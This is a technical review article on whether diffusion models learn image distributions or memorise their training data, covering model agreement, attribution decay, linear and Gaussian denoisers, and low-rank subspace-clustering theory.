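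These models had all trained on the same photographs, so they could have agreed by copying them. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on very small sets do copy, usually turning each starting noise into the same training image as the copying denoiser would. With larger training sets the agreement weakened, then returned once the models were generating new images. High agreement shows that two models have learned much the same distribution, but it could be the empirical distribution of the training images. The experiment with separate training sets is needed to rule that out.

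Two diffusion models with the same distribution should turn the same noise into the same picture, because the distribution fixes the score at every noise level, and the score fixes the path a deterministic sampler follows. This is not true of other generative models, such as GANs and variational autoencoders (another older kind of generator). A GAN turns a list of random numbers into an image, and *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) points out that rotating the list first changes which list produces which image but not the distribution of images. Two GANs could therefore both learn the right distribution and never produce the same image from the same list. For this reason, the little agreement that Zhang and colleagues found between GANs, or between variational autoencoders, does not show that these models failed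 to capture the underlying distribution, as they inferred.

Diffusion models agree less with each other when they fill in a missing part of an image. Zhang and colleagues found that agreement on this task was strong among U-Nets and among transformers but dropped markedly between the two types. They suspect that the sampler gives the networks noisy images unlike those in training. If so, different architectures learn the same function only where the training data constrain it well.

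### Removing an image or an artist

*Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, *Nature Communications*, August 2026) describes a different kind of test. The test keeps the starting noise and removes part of the training data. If the output stays the same, it did not depend on what was removed. A model that used the empirically optimal denoiser would fail this test whenever the training images were all different, because the sampler would have to return a different training image once the one it had copied was removed.

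The straightforward way to run the test is to train a new model without each image in turn, but that takes far too much computation. MIT's *When AI art has no author* explains that earlier work therefore estimated an image's influence without removing the image. Dai and Gifford built a diffusion ensemble, a group of networks that train separately on overlapping parts of the data and whose estimates the sampler averages at every step. Each image has a code of ones and zeros that determines which networks train on it. To remove an image, the researchers drop every network that trained on it. Each image's code is different, but all the codes have the same number of ones, so every other image still has at least one remaining network that trained on it.

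Six networks with three ones in each code give 20 codes, enough to remove any one of 20 images without retraining. Twenty networks with ten ones in each code give 184,756 codes, which would cover every image in the largest training set Dai and Gifford used.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on sets of 256 to 162,770 images from seven public datasets. For each generated image, they removed each unit of training data in turn and recorded the largest change in the output. A unit was a single image in 16 of the ensembles, all pictures of one person in six, and all works by one artist in two. In each case the largest change was smaller for bigger training sets, which they call attribution decay. One ensemble, trained on 50,000 artworks, generated an image whose nearest match in the training set was *View of Castel Gandolfo* by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's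 work left the image largely unchanged. With an ensemble trained on only 1,336 artworks, removing the work of the closest match's artist changed the generated image considerably.

Dai and Gifford divided a collection of handwritten digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, so that the share of data removed stayed fixed as the training set grew. The largest change still shrank between 256 and 8,192 digits, so the trend is not only due to a single image being a smaller share of a larger set. They also trained 1,280 ordinary models, each with one digit missing, and found the same decline between training sets of 256 and 1,024. This confirms the ensemble method on small sets of simple images. For larger sets, the method assumes that an ensemble behaves like a single network, but averaging may dilute the influence of an image that only some of its networks have seen.

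The influence was small but not zero. When the researchers rounded all pixels to black or white so that outputs could match exactly, only 14 of 3,731 generated digits stayed the same under every possible removal.

Duplicates make attribution decay harder to interpret. If a training set contains 100 copies of a photograph, deleting one leaves 99, and a model that can only copy would still reproduce the photograph. The output would be an exact copy of all 100 files, but it could not be attributed to any one of them. Dai and Gifford suspect that attribution decays because many images contain the same features, and they expect that removing duplicates could make outputs easier to attribute. Attribution decay is therefore good evidence that most outputs do not depend on one image or one artist, but weaker evidence that a model has learned the right distribution.

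The finding has quickly become part of the copyright dispute. Dai and Gifford note that a developer could use unattributability to deny access to the original work, which an infringement claim normally has to establish. Yavuz (2026) discusses David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* in *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, a column in *The Art Newspaper*. A model that never trained on the painting might still produce something like it from parodies and other indirect traces. Dai told Yavuz that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is", which he called ironic. Yavuz doubts that such an argument will persuade anyone who regards the training itself as theft.

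### Agreeing on the wrong distribution

Two models trained on separate samples can agree and still both be wrong. If two people fit straight lines to separate samples of points from the same curve, then with enough points their lines will almost coincide, but neither will match the curve. The agreement shows that variance is low, but not that bias is. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as near-zero variance, which they describe as "agnostic to model bias", so their definition is weaker than Marion and Wu's requirement of novelty and fidelity. They take the quality of the generated portraits as a sign that the bias is low too, but warn that good-looking images do not guarantee it.

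Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan asked how much of the agreement a model as simple as the straight line would produce. Among denoisers that only multiply the noisy image by a fixed matrix and add a constant, the one that fits the training data best is

D(z, σ) = μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(z − μ)

Here μ is the average training image, I is the identity matrix and Σ is the covariance, a table of how each pair of pixel values varies together. The covariance has principal directions, which are patterns of pixels such as an overall brightening, and the data have a variance λ along each. Along each direction, the denoiser keeps a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of the noisy image's difference from the average. At σ² = 1, it keeps 80 per cent where λ is 4 and about 1 per cent where λ is 0.01. The denoiser uses only the mean and covariance of the training set.

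The researchers trained U-Nets and transformers on two separate sets of 30,000 faces from the FFHQ dataset, at 32 by 32 pixels. Given the same noise, the networks generated similar faces, as in the earlier experiments. The linear denoisers for the two sets agreed almost perfectly, and their outputs looked like the networks' faces. Large random samples from the same collection have nearly the same mean and covariance, so two models can agree on much of an image without having learned anything more complicated than those statistics. But at 64 by 64 pixels, the linear outputs looked visibly worse than the networks', especially around edges.

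To see what happens when the simple statistics differ, Wang and colleagues sorted the faces by their position along the second principal direction and trained networks on different parts of the range. These networks agreed much less than networks trained on random splits. Both explanations predict this, because sorting also changes the distribution each network should learn. Longer training gave a more specific result, as the networks' outputs first approached the linear prediction and later drifted away from it. As they drifted, agreement between networks trained on the two sets fell. But the drift came earlier and was stronger with smaller training sets, so some of the lost agreement was probably the start of memorisation.

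Other measurements show that the mean and covariance explain only part of the agreement. Across starting noises, how close an output was to the linear prediction had a correlation of only 0.24 with how well the two networks agreed, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. A theory based on the covariance predicted where pairs of linear denoisers would disagree, with a correlation of up to 0.94. For images generated by U-Nets trained on 30,000 faces, the correlation was 0.33, and the networks disagreed by much more than the theory predicted. The U-Nets had evidently learned things that a linear denoiser cannot represent, and those things varied more between training sets.

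The same theory shows how a model can stop copying and still have the wrong distribution. A linear denoiser fitted to N examples behaves, on average, like the ideal one at a higher noise variance κ, which solves

κ = σ² + (n/N) · κ · average of λ/(λ + κ)

The average is over all n directions. In an extreme case, the data have variance 1 in every direction and there are half as many examples as dimensions, so n/N is 2. As σ goes to zero, the equation reduces to 1 = 2/(1 + κ), which gives κ = 1. The denoiser then halves every deviation from the average image, even though there is no noise left to remove. In photographs, this excess shrinkage mostly affects the low-variance directions, which carry fine detail. Trained U-Nets had the same fault. When they were trained on 3,000 faces of 64 by 64 pixels, their outputs were no closer to the training set than to a separate set of faces, so they had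 stopped memorising. Yet the generated faces were too smooth and too much like the average face, and this bias disappeared only at around 30,000 training faces.

### What agreement can miss

*Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) constructs a case where two models agree closely and both miss the most important feature of the data. The data follow a bell curve with variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is 1 + β. That direction represents a hidden factor, such as lighting, that changes many pixels together. Each model estimates the covariance from N examples, then generates a sample by multiplying a list of n random numbers by the square root of its estimate. Maillard and Goldt fit the two models to separate training sets and give both the same random numbers.

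The overlap between the two outputs, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, rises smoothly towards 1 as N/n grows. Finding the hidden factor depends on a separate threshold, N = n/β², and the two models' leading directions begin to line up only above it. If β is 0.5, the threshold is four examples per dimension. By the paper's formula, without regularisation, the outputs already have an overlap of about 0.94 at that point, even though the leading directions are still unrelated. This is possible because the overlap averages over all n directions, and the factor is only one of them.

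Maillard and Goldt connect this to two ways of measuring the distance between distributions. In their model, the overlap controls the Kullback–Leibler divergence per dimension, which barely changes with an error in a single direction. The maximum-sliced distance instead measures the difference along the one direction in which the two distributions differ most, so it stays large until the models find the factor. For more complicated data, agreement may not control even the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Two models that generate the same few kinds of image and leave out all the others can agree closely while both are badly wrong.

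The method had to change for photographs, because their coarse patterns vary so much more than their fine ones that any two models come to share the same leading directions almost at once, whether or not they have learned a hidden factor. Maillard and Goldt removed this effect by measuring correlations between spatial frequencies, the waves of different widths that add up to an image. The corrected measure showed a sharp transition as the training set grew, both in CelebA images from U-Nets they had trained and in the images that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had generated. This supports the optimistic reading for large training sets, because networks trained on them match in a main factor as well as in the rest.

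A control experiment by Maillard and Goldt supports the sceptics. They randomly shifted the sine waves that make up each CelebA image, which destroys the relations between frequencies but keeps the strength of each one. Linear models fitted to the scrambled images agreed as well as before, while the corrected measure stayed near zero. So linear models, at least, can score high on agreement without having learned how the parts of a face fit together.

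Separate training sets can also yield similar images without a trained network. Hunt and colleagues applied their patch-based denoiser directly to two separate training sets and generated images from the same noise. The outputs from the two sets were similar to each other and to those of U-Nets and transformers trained for 10 to 30 passes through the data. Depending on the dataset and architecture, the denoiser accounted for roughly 85 to 93 per cent of the variation in a typical network output. The match slowly worsened as the networks trained further. Much of the early agreement between networks may come from combining local information in the same way, so it remains unclear how much they have learned about the image as a whole.

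A more direct test is to train networks on known distributions. Zhang and colleagues used a mixture of bell curves, each confined to a few dimensions, and found that the network's score approached the true one as the number of examples grew. They also trained one diffusion model on samples from another, whose output served as the underlying distribution. When given the same starting noise, the two models produced matching outputs 80 per cent of the time, although a distribution that came from a network may be unusually easy for another network to learn. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained denoisers on artificial images and found that they were nearly optimal on pictures made of smooth regions with smooth edges. But on pictures of a single disc, which varied only in position, size and brightness, a network trained on 100,000 examples still removed noise less well than the best possible denoiser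 when the noise was low.

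## Low-capacity models that explain when the distribution is learned

A network can avoid the curse of dimensionality only if something restricts the possible answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme case of this in *Diffusion Models Learn Low-Dimensional Distributions via Subspace Clustering*. They assume that images vary in only a few directions, and they restrict the denoiser to a formula whose only adjustable part is the choice of those directions. The number of training examples it needs then grows with the intrinsic dimension d, instead of exponentially with the number of pixels. They revised the theory in July 2026, with a stricter condition for the general case, and published it that year in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* as *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*.

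### Images as a mixture of low-rank Gaussians

A flat sheet through the origin of three-dimensional space is a two-dimensional subspace, because two numbers are enough to locate any point on it. A d-dimensional subspace of the space of images works the same way. It contains every image we can make by adding together d fixed patterns of pixels in different amounts. The theory generates each example as

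x = Ua + e

The d columns of the table U are the patterns, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The list a holds d independent draws from a standard Gaussian, which set the amount of each pattern, and e is a small error, such as noise from a camera sensor. Without the error, the data follow a low-rank Gaussian distribution. Its covariance has rank d rather than n because the data vary in only d directions.

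A single subspace would be a poor model of a collection that contains both frogs and lorries, so the full model has K subspaces, each with its own patterns Uₖ. An example comes from subspace k with probability πₖ. Wang and colleagues support this with earlier studies that found images lie on several separate curved surfaces of low dimension. A small piece of a curved surface is nearly flat, so a subspace can approximate it. They also cite a study that put the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet at only about 40.

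### With one subspace, training is principal component analysis

The best linear denoiser keeps a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of the noisy image along a direction in which the data have variance λ. Here the variance is 1 along the d patterns and, ignoring the small error, 0 in every other direction, so the ideal denoiser is

D(z, σ) = UUᵀz / (1 + σ²)

Multiplying z by Uᵀ measures how much of each of the d patterns the noisy image contains. Multiplying those d amounts by U rebuilds an image from the patterns. Together, the two steps project z onto the subspace and discard everything else. Wang and colleagues compare Uᵀ to the encoder of a U-Net and U to its decoder, though the comparison is loose because a real U-Net has many nonlinear layers.

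Training keeps this formula fixed and adjusts only U. To see which U it will choose, we put z = xᵢ + σε into the squared error and average over the noise. The terms that contain ε only once average to zero, and what remains for each example is

‖xᵢ‖² − [(1 + 2σ²)/(1 + σ²)²] · ‖Uᵀxᵢ‖² + σ²d/(1 + σ²)²

The first and last terms do not depend on U. In the middle term, ‖Uᵀxᵢ‖² is the part of the example's squared length that lies in the subspace, and the factor in front of it is positive at every noise level. The loss is therefore lowest when the sum of ‖Uᵀxᵢ‖² over all examples is highest, however the designer weights the noise levels. Finding the subspace that captures the most of the data's squared length is principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method.

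Suppose four examples lie in a plane at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the denoiser can use only one pattern. A horizontal pattern captures 18 of the total squared length of 20. At σ² = 1 the factor is 3/4, so the four errors add up to 20 − (3/4)(18) + 1 = 7.5. A vertical pattern captures only 2, so its errors add up to 20 − (3/4)(2) + 1 = 19.5. Both totals depend on σ, but the vertical pattern never has the lower total.

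The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents PCA as a denoising problem, that of recovering clean low-rank data from noisy observations. In this view, the projection that PCA finds approximates the denoiser.

### How many examples one subspace needs

If the error e is zero, every training example lies in the true subspace. Any d examples drawn at random are almost certainly linearly independent, so they determine the subspace. With fewer than d examples, some columns of U can point in any of the remaining directions without changing the loss. The threshold is therefore N ≥ d. It does not depend on n, so this model needs no more examples for photographs with ten times as many pixels if they vary in the same number of directions.

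With errors in the data, the recovery is approximate. For N ≥ d, Wang and colleagues prove that

distance ≤ c · √(Σᵢ ‖eᵢ‖²) / (√N − √(d − 1))

The distance compares the learned projection UUᵀ with the true one, entry by entry, and c is a constant. The bound fails with probability at most 2^(−(N − d + 1)) plus a term that shrinks exponentially with N. At the threshold, N = d, the first term is one half, and the bound is very loose because its denominator is close to zero. If d is 10 and all errors are about the same size, the bound with 40 examples is about a tenth of the bound with 10. So in practice a model needs somewhat more than d examples, but the number is still proportional to d.

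Below the threshold, the theorem guarantees that at least one optimal solution is badly wrong. With d = 3, two examples and no errors, the distance can be √2, because one of the three learned directions can lie entirely outside the true subspace.

Finding the subspace amounts to learning the whole distribution only because the theory fixes everything else, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1 along every pattern. A model could not accurately estimate a different variance for each pattern from d examples.

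### With several subspaces, training is subspace clustering

For a mixture, the ideal denoiser projects the noisy image onto each of the K subspaces and takes a weighted average:

D(z, σ) = [1/(1 + σ²)] · Σₖ wₖ UₖUₖᵀz

When the subspaces all have the same dimension, the weight wₖ is proportional to πₖ · exp(‖Uₖᵀz‖² / 2σ²(1 + σ²)), so the subspace that captures most of the noisy image gets the most weight. These weights form the same kind of softmax as in the copying denoiser and also concentrate on fewer terms as the noise falls, but they average K projections instead of N stored images.

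Because the softmax makes the loss hard to analyse, Wang and colleagues replace it with hard assignment, which gives all the weight to one subspace. They first replace ‖Uₖᵀz‖² with its average over the noise, ‖Uₖᵀxᵢ‖² + σ²d. The σ²d term is the same for every subspace, so it cancels. Then they round the largest weight up to one and the others down to zero. This assigns each training example to the subspace on which its clean version has the largest projection.

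The calculation for one subspace now applies to each example separately, and minimising the training loss means maximising

Σₖ Σ_{i in cluster k} ‖Uₖᵀxᵢ‖²

where cluster k contains the examples assigned to subspace k. Statisticians know this problem as subspace clustering. It resembles the familiar task of sorting points into groups around K centres, except that each group gathers around a flat sheet. If we knew which examples belonged together, we could run PCA on each group. If we knew the subspaces, we could sort the examples. Training has to find both at once.

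This circularity is why mixtures need more data. The 2024 version stated that at least d examples from each subspace were enough, given small errors. The 2026 version requires

N_min ≥ C · K⁶ · (d log K + log N)

where N_min is the number of examples from the least represented subspace and C is an unspecified constant. For a fixed K, the requirement still grows in proportion to d, apart from the slow growth of log N. But K⁶ is 64 for two subspaces and a million for ten.

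The sixth power comes from ruling out wrong groupings. For each true subspace, some learned cluster contains at least 1/K of the subspace's examples, but these may not be a typical sample. In the worst case, they are the examples with the least of some pattern. Their amounts of it are around 1/K in size, so the squares are around 1/K², and the cluster's total variation along that pattern is only about 1/K³ of the number of examples from that subspace. The proof requires at least this much variation in every direction and for every possible subset at once. The probability of this depends on the square of 1/K³, which gives K⁶.

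The condition is sufficient, but nobody has shown that it is necessary. The theory shows that recovery can fail if some subspace has fewer than d examples. It does not cover cases between d and the much larger number the condition requires.

The theorem also requires very clean data, with the error in each example smaller than a small constant times √d/N. A typical example has length √d, so with 10,000 examples the error in each must be less than a ten-thousandth of the example's length. This requirement gets stricter as the number of examples grows, so it is more likely to reflect the method of proof than a real obstacle to learning.

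### Tests on artificial data

To test the thresholds, Wang and colleagues generated data with n = 48, subspaces of 2 to 8 dimensions and between 2 and 15 training examples. They made 20 datasets for each combination. On each dataset, they trained the restricted denoiser by gradient descent on the diffusion loss, and also solved the PCA or clustering problem that is equivalent in theory. Both methods went from failure to success as the number of examples grew, for one, two and three subspaces.

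With two subspaces of two dimensions, the expression K⁶ · d log K is about 89, several times the largest number of examples in the experiment. The 2026 condition looks far too pessimistic, at least for small K. But in the case of two subspaces, the researchers helped gradient descent by grouping the examples by their pairwise similarity and starting training from the subspaces that this suggested. The theorems describe the best possible solution, and from a random start, training might settle on a worse one.

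The more demanding test was to train a U-Net on the same kind of data without giving it the formula. In the 2024 experiments, the network had about 54 million parameters, enough to memorise the examples. To measure novelty, the researchers drew fresh samples from the true distribution and set a cut-off distance so that 95 per cent of them were farther than this from every training example. They then calculated the share of the U-Net's samples that were beyond the same cut-off, which would be 95 per cent for a perfect model.

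For intrinsic dimensions of 8, 10 and 12, the share of novel samples followed the ratio N/d. The fitted curve reached 95 per cent at a ratio of 50.2. Because the U-Net was not given the formula, it needed about fifty times as many examples as the one-subspace threshold of N = d, but the ratio that sets the threshold in the theory still predicts when this far more flexible network stops copying. The dimensions tested differ by a factor of only 1.5, so this is weak evidence that the proportionality holds over a wide range.

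### Tests on photographs

Nobody knows the intrinsic dimension of photographs, so Wang and colleagues estimated it from trained networks. They computed the denoiser's Jacobian, a table of how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes. In the theory, the rank of this table at a suitable noise level equals the intrinsic dimension. A real network always responds slightly in every direction, so they counted the directions needed to account for just over 98 per cent of the total squared response, and averaged over images from 15 starting noises. For images of 3,072 numbers each, the estimates were 10.8 for CIFAR-10, 11.5 for CelebA, 15.8 for FFHQ and 16.7 for AFHQ, a set of animal faces.

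The directions have some visible meaning. In a model trained on faces from works of art, moving the noisy image along one of the leading directions changed the gender, hairstyle or colouring of the finished face, but moving it the same distance in a random direction changed very little.

When the researchers trained U-Nets on subsets of these four datasets, the share of novel images again rose with N/d. The fitted curve reached 95 per cent at a ratio of 630.3, which corresponds to about 6,800 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,500 for AFHQ. The rise was also much more gradual than on artificial data, where the share went from 5 to 95 per cent as the ratio roughly doubled. On photographs, the same rise took almost a ninefold increase in the ratio. The 2024 version reported an exception to the trend: CelebA needed more images than FFHQ, even though CelebA's estimated dimension is lower. The theory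 therefore correctly predicts the direction of the effect for photographs, but not the number of images needed.

The estimated dimensions are lower than one would expect for colour photographs, partly because of the method. The rank varied with the noise level, and the researchers chose the level at which it was lowest in all four datasets. At high noise, the denoiser suppresses any direction whose variance is small compared with σ². If two directions have variances of 100 and 1, a linear denoiser at σ = 10 keeps half of the first and about 1 per cent of the second, so the second hardly counts towards the rank. At σ = 1 it keeps 99 per cent and 50 per cent, so both count. An estimate of 10.8 is closer to the number of coarse patterns in CIFAR-10 than to the number of ways in which its images differ.

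Wang and colleagues needed far more directions when they tried to reproduce the output of real networks. They fitted a mixture of low-rank Gaussians directly to each dataset, using the mean and leading directions of each class. The mixture for CIFAR-10 had ten components with 200 directions each. FFHQ has no labelled classes, so they sorted the faces into five groups by computer and used 500 directions for each. They then generated images from each mixture's exact score and measured how far these lay from the images a trained diffusion model made from the same 10,000 starting noises. As a baseline, they did the same with a single Gaussian that had the mean and covariance of the whole dataset. They conclude that mixtures of low-rank Gaussians approximate real image distributions well, but the mixtures they fitted had separate means and unequal variances, which the theorems exclude.

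### How far a single Gaussian goes

The single Gaussian in that comparison, whose ideal denoiser is the linear one, is a serious alternative. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, Wang and Vastola (2024) measured how closely this denoiser matches the networks that Karras and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10, FFHQ and AFHQ.

At high noise, theory says that they should match whatever the data look like. When σ is much larger than the spread of the whole dataset, the distances from the noisy point to the training images are almost equal in proportion to σ. The copying denoiser then gives each image a weight close to 1/N, plus a small correction that changes linearly with z. Adding up the weighted images then gives

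D(z, σ) ≈ μ + Σ(z − μ)/σ²

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance. The Gaussian's denoiser reduces to the same expression. Wang and Vastola compare this to seeing an object from so far away that its shape no longer matters. At these noise levels, a model that copies and a model that generalises do nearly the same thing, so any difference between them has to arise at lower noise.

The argument requires σ to be well above the square root of the total variance, which is about 28 for images the size of CIFAR-10's with a pixel standard deviation of 0.5. In the experiments, the approximation held at much lower noise levels. Above a noise level of 1.08, the Gaussian accounted for more than 99 per cent of the squared size of the network's score on all three datasets. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because every score contains the term −z/σ², which dominates when the noise is high. The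 sampling paths are a harder test, since small errors can build up along them. From the same starting noise, the Gaussian's path stayed close to the network's down to a noise level of about 1.9 for CIFAR-10 and 4.4 for the two sets of faces.

Wang and Vastola used this to save computation. They replaced the first part of sampling with a single evaluation of the Gaussian formula and switched to the network at σ = 12.9. For CIFAR-10, this cut the number of network runs from 35 to 25 and slightly improved the FID, from 1.958 to 1.934. FID is a standard measure of how closely the overall statistics of generated images match those of real ones, and lower is better. In those early steps, the network had evidently added little beyond what the mean and covariance provide.

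At low noise, the single Gaussian gets the layout and colours of an image roughly right but misses edges and textures. It is still closer to the trained network than the copying denoiser is. To find a closer match, Wang and Vastola sorted the training images into clusters and fitted a Gaussian to each. The number of clusters can range from one, which gives the single Gaussian, to one per image, which gives the copying denoiser. At low noise, the match with the CIFAR-10 network improved up to about 100 clusters and then got worse, so the network behaves like a model that groups the images without separating every one.

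These results give some support to the picture of the data as many flat pieces joined together. At σ = 0.1, a mixture of 200 Gaussians with 384 directions each matched the CIFAR-10 network as well as 10 Gaussians with 1,024 directions each. Smaller pieces of the data therefore need fewer directions, as they would on a curved surface. The number of directions needed also rose as the noise fell, from no more than 100 at σ = 10, which is another reason to be cautious about a single figure for intrinsic dimension. Wang and Vastola say that all their mixtures were far from perfect at low noise, and they tested only small images without captions.

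### What the theorems take for granted

Several assumptions that make the mixture theory solvable do not hold for photographs. The most restrictive is that the K subspaces are at right angles, so no two kinds of image can share a pattern. Yet pictures of cats and dogs can both become brighter overall, or lighter on the left than on the right. Shared patterns would make it harder to tell which group an example belongs to, and the proof relies on this being easy. Setting every mean to zero is also unrealistic, because a Gaussian centred on zero makes an image and its negative equally likely.

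Hard assignment causes a different problem, because it uses the clean training example to choose a subspace, and no clean example is available during sampling. The formula that the theorem analyses can therefore be used for training but not for generating images, and a sampler has to go back to the softmax weights. Rounding these weights to a hard assignment matters least when the noise is low and the subspaces are easy to tell apart.

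The theory also takes K and d as given, and assumes that all subspaces have the same dimension and are equally common. If d is too high, the extra columns of U fit the errors in the training data, and the denoiser treats those directions as if they had variance 1. A network trained on photographs has to learn the right number of directions, so the theory leaves out part of the problem.

Related work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) studies a neural network with far fewer hidden units than training examples. It shows that the training loss has a local minimum where the network learns a low-rank approximation of the best linear denoiser for each Gaussian, using variances estimated from the data. *Denoising Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses a network whose first layer is random and fixed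 and whose second layer has limited rank. For data from a single low-rank Gaussian, the best solution again keeps only the leading directions, after a correction for the covariance of the first layer's outputs.

These models all learn from few examples because a limit on rank or on the number of units leaves them few degrees of freedom. The patch-based denoiser of Hunt and colleagues benefits similarly because it estimates each pixel from a limited part of the image. A U-Net with 54 million parameters has no such rank limit, and Wang and colleagues concede that their theory cannot explain why such a network memorises.

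## Why a low-capacity model cannot memorise

In the December 2024 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues concede in their remarks on the theorem for one subspace that "our theory cannot explain why diffusion models memorize training data", because their formula for the denoiser is much less over-parameterised than a U-Net. They leave the over-parameterised case to future work. The July 2026 version states the limit as a condition, that the result holds "under suitable network parameterization", and explains that a U-Net is too nonlinear to analyse in the same way. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, which shares two authors with the paper, makes the same point about linear models of Gaussian mixtures in general.

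The theorems are still correct, but the restricted model's threshold is different from that of U-Nets. U-Nets stop copying their training data once they have enough examples. The restricted model succeeds once it has d examples, but it does not copy whether it has fewer or more than that.

### Failing to learn without copying

Suppose there is one training example and the model may use one pattern. Principal component analysis then picks the line through the example and the origin. The formula fixes the variance along that line at 1, so each sample's position on the line is drawn from a standard Gaussian. If the example lies at distance 1 from the origin, about 5 per cent of samples fall within 0.1 of it, and just as many fall within 0.1 of its mirror image across the origin, which was not in the training set. Moving the example out to distance 3 along the same line does not change the model,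 because the model learns only the line from the example, not where on the line the example was.

A larger case shows how badly such a model can fail without copying. Suppose n = 48, d = 6 and N = 4, which is within the range of the tests on artificial data, and the examples contain no errors. The four examples determine four of the six directions. The other two can point anywhere in the remaining 44 dimensions without changing the training loss, and if we pick them at random, they will be almost entirely wrong. On average, a third of each sample's squared length lies in those two directions, so the model has not learned the distribution.

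Its samples are nevertheless as far from the training examples, on average, as two fresh draws from the true distribution are from each other. A sample and a training example each have an average squared length of 6. Because the sample is independent of the example, these add up to an average squared distance of 12, or a distance of about 3.5. A copy would be at distance 0, and only about one sample in 1,000 comes within distance 1 of a given training example of typical length.

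The 54-million-parameter U-Net fails differently on this kind of data, by copying its training examples when it has too few. In the December 2024 experiments, Wang and colleagues compared how far apart the network's samples were with how far apart true samples were. The ratio was close to 0 when the network copied and reached about 1 at roughly 60 examples per dimension in each subspace. This measure would not detect the restricted model's failure. With four examples, that model would score 1 because its samples are spread out exactly as true samples are, but in the wrong subspace.

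Part of the theory carries over to U-Nets, because with only four examples no method can identify the right six-dimensional subspace from the data alone. But six examples without errors are enough for the restricted model, whereas the U-Net would need about 360 per subspace. The theory does not explain why the U-Net still reproduces training examples between those two numbers, where the data already determine the subspace.

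### Two training examples on a line

An example small enough to solve by hand shows exactly what the restricted model lacks. Suppose the two training examples, drawn from a standard normal distribution, are −1 and +1. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) analyses the same pair of points.

These examples have mean 0 and variance 1, so the formula for the best linear denoiser reduces to

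D(z, σ) = z/(1 + σ²)

This is also the formula of Wang and colleagues with n = d = 1, and it is the ideal denoiser for the standard normal distribution, so a sampler that uses it generates that distribution. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, state more generally that the best linear denoiser generates a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of its training data, whatever the data's distribution.

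The two draws here, −1 and +1, happen to have exactly the mean and variance of the underlying distribution. If they had been 0.2 and 0.6, the best linear denoiser would have generated a bell curve centred on 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. That curve would match the underlying distribution poorly, but it would still be a continuous spread of numbers rather than copies of the two draws.

For the empirically optimal denoiser, we weight −1 and +1 by the probability that each produced z. The two weights are proportional to exp(−z/σ²) and exp(z/σ²), and the weighted average is

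m(z, σ) = tanh(z/σ²)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 through zero. As σ shrinks, this denoiser looks more like a step function, and a sampler that uses it returns only −1 and +1.

At σ = 0.1, the linear denoiser has slope 0.99 everywhere, while the copying denoiser has slope 100 at zero. Given a noisy point at 0.02, the linear denoiser returns 0.0198 and the copying denoiser returns 0.96. If we start sampling at σ = 1 from the points 0.1 and 0.2 and take very small steps, the linear denoiser moves them to 0.07 and 0.14, while the copying denoiser moves both to +1.

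The training loss favours the copying denoiser. At σ = 0.5, the average squared error of the linear one is σ²/(1 + σ²) = 0.20. For the copying one it is

exp(−1/2σ²) × average of 1/cosh(ε/σ)

where ε is a standard Gaussian draw. At σ = 0.5 this comes to 0.069, about a third as much. On fresh numbers from the standard normal distribution, the order is reversed. The linear denoiser's error is still 0.20, and the copying denoiser's rises to about 0.43. So the loss that training reduces would pick the worse of the two if both were available. The low-capacity model avoids copying only because no value of its slope gives the lower loss.

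The distance-ratio test cannot distinguish which denoiser copies here. With only two training examples on a line, any number between 0.5 and 2 is less than a third as far from +1 as from −1. By that test, 57 per cent of the samples from a perfect model would count as copies. But a linear denoiser trained on −1 and +1 is the same function as one trained on −1.22, 0 and +1.22, because both sets have mean 0 and, to within rounding, variance 1, so it cannot reproduce both sets.

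Levine and Weiss ran the same check with faces. They trained a linear denoiser on CelebA photographs, generated a new dataset from it, and trained a second linear denoiser on only the generated images. The two models produced very similar pictures from the same starting noise. The first model's output therefore could not have depended on anything it retained about particular people beyond their contribution to the mean and covariance.

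Slightly more flexible denoisers fall between the linear denoiser and the copying one. In the two-example case, adding a cubic term to the linear denoiser introduces one more parameter and lowers the minimum loss at σ = 0.5 to 0.12, closing about 60 per cent of the gap. By Levine and Weiss's analysis, a cubic denoiser generates a distribution whose log density is a polynomial of degree four. Such a distribution can have two peaks, but it cannot consist of two separate points. Levine and Weiss also trained a denoiser of degree 27 on CelebA, and some of its samples closely resembled training portraits while others were new.

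### Free means and the number of components

Wang and colleagues' model would not reproduce its training data exactly even if it had one subspace for every training example, each a line through that example and the origin. For the training examples −1 and +1, the two lines are the same, and the model still generates the standard normal distribution. For images, each sample would be a training image multiplied by a random number, so it would show the same picture with more or less contrast, and half the time as a negative. A viewer might reasonably call some of these samples copies, although most would be far from the original in pixel distance. But the theorem requires subspaces at right angles to each other, and at most 3,072 such lines fit in the space of CIFAR-10 images, far fewer than the number of training images.

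Low dimension alone does not prevent memorisation. A curve is one-dimensional, yet it can pass through any finite set of images. Similarly, a nonlinear network could memorise its training images even if its middle layer held only a single number. A flexible enough encoder could use that number as an index of the nearest training image, and the decoder could then return that image. A limit on rank prevents this only because the restricted model is built from linear projections.

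A model can copy training examples only if it can place a narrow component away from the origin. Buchanan and colleagues study a family of denoisers that can do this. Each is the ideal denoiser for a mixture of M Gaussians, with every mean and variance trainable. If M equals N, putting one mean on each training example and setting all the variances to zero gives exactly the empirically optimal denoiser.

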